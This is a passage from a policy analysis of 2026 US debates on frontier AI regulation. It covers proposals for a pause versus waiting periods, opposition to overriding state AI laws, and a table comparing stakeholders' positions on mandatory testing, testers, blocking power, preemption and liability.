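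This handles capture and abuse of power better than the companies' proposals do, but it depends on a government that can hire and keep scarce experts, and the testing centre's recent record is discouraging. Khan thinks direct government assessment could still be quicker than building a private market from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers.

Others think no set of tests is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume as slowly as possible if China is determined to race. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but expects their effects to be small. His group's model predicts these median delays:

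| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from people who already favour a pause. But even if they are too low by a factor of three, the longer waiting period would delay automated research by only about six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei says would help a lot.

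The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint, less patiently, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he revised that to 85.

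Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that it would delay great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build AI safely. Lifland replies that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so keeping the risk very low probably requires an international agreement. The two disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, which nobody has reliably estimated.

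The pause in Lifland's plan would signal good faith to China, but it would also use up some of the lead that gives the United States bargaining power. Still, if he is right about the many years, Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Governments could prepare for that possibility now by learning to verify what large data centres are doing, which any agreement would require.

### Unions, consumer groups and the states

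Groups that agree on little else oppose overriding state AI laws. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against a moratorium on such laws, and 17 Republican governors also objected. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen opposed it too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

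Their best argument is that states have acted while Congress hasn't. Unions have looked to state legislatures for limits on automated hiring and firing, and consumer groups rely on state attorneys general to bring cases. State officials could also lose power under a federal law, which is a reason to treat their warnings about one with some caution. The companies say their plans would leave child protection to the states, but lawyers could argue for years about where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins.

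Overriding state laws could also leave the public without protection for years. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but Khan expects the tests, standards and assessors that would replace it to take years to put in place. To avoid this gap, Congress could override each state duty only after an official certified that the matching federal duty was working. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules for longer.

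Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Cimino said in October that the draft bill would preserve state common law on liability, so Anthropic's position has changed less on that question than on the others.

### Positions on five questions

A dash means that the position is mainly about other questions.

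| Position | Mandatory testing | Who tests | Power to block | State laws | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Yes, for large developers | Independent evaluators without financial ties to the developer | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Override only with an equally strong federal law | Fines tied to global revenue |
| Anthropic, October draft | Yes | Evaluators that certify themselves and that developers may pay | Only through a federal court | Override frontier safety laws | Keep state common law |
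| Amodei, November | Yes | Government or licensed private testers, plus embedded evaluators | Yes, including internal use | Federal minimum; states can go further in most areas | Keep fault-based claims; compliance is no shield |
| Hassabis | Voluntary at first | Industry-funded body under US oversight | Possibly later, through access to the market | One US-led standard | – |
| Altman's forum | Certification | US-led international body | By withholding models and markets | One US-led standard | – |
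| OpenAI, June paper | Yes, once CAISI is ready | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | No | Override laws on the same risks | No blanket safe harbour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No | – | No | Override with one federal standard | Punish harmful uses |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No; disclosure and incident reports instead | – | No | – | – |
| ARI | Yes | Government first, private assessors later | Yes, with court review after 72 hours | States can go further | – |
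| AI Futures Project | Yes | Government or licensed private testers, plus embedded evaluators | Yes, and a pause as soon as possible | – | – |
| Unions, consumer groups and state officials | Views differ | Views differ | Views differ | Oppose broad override | Keep state claims |
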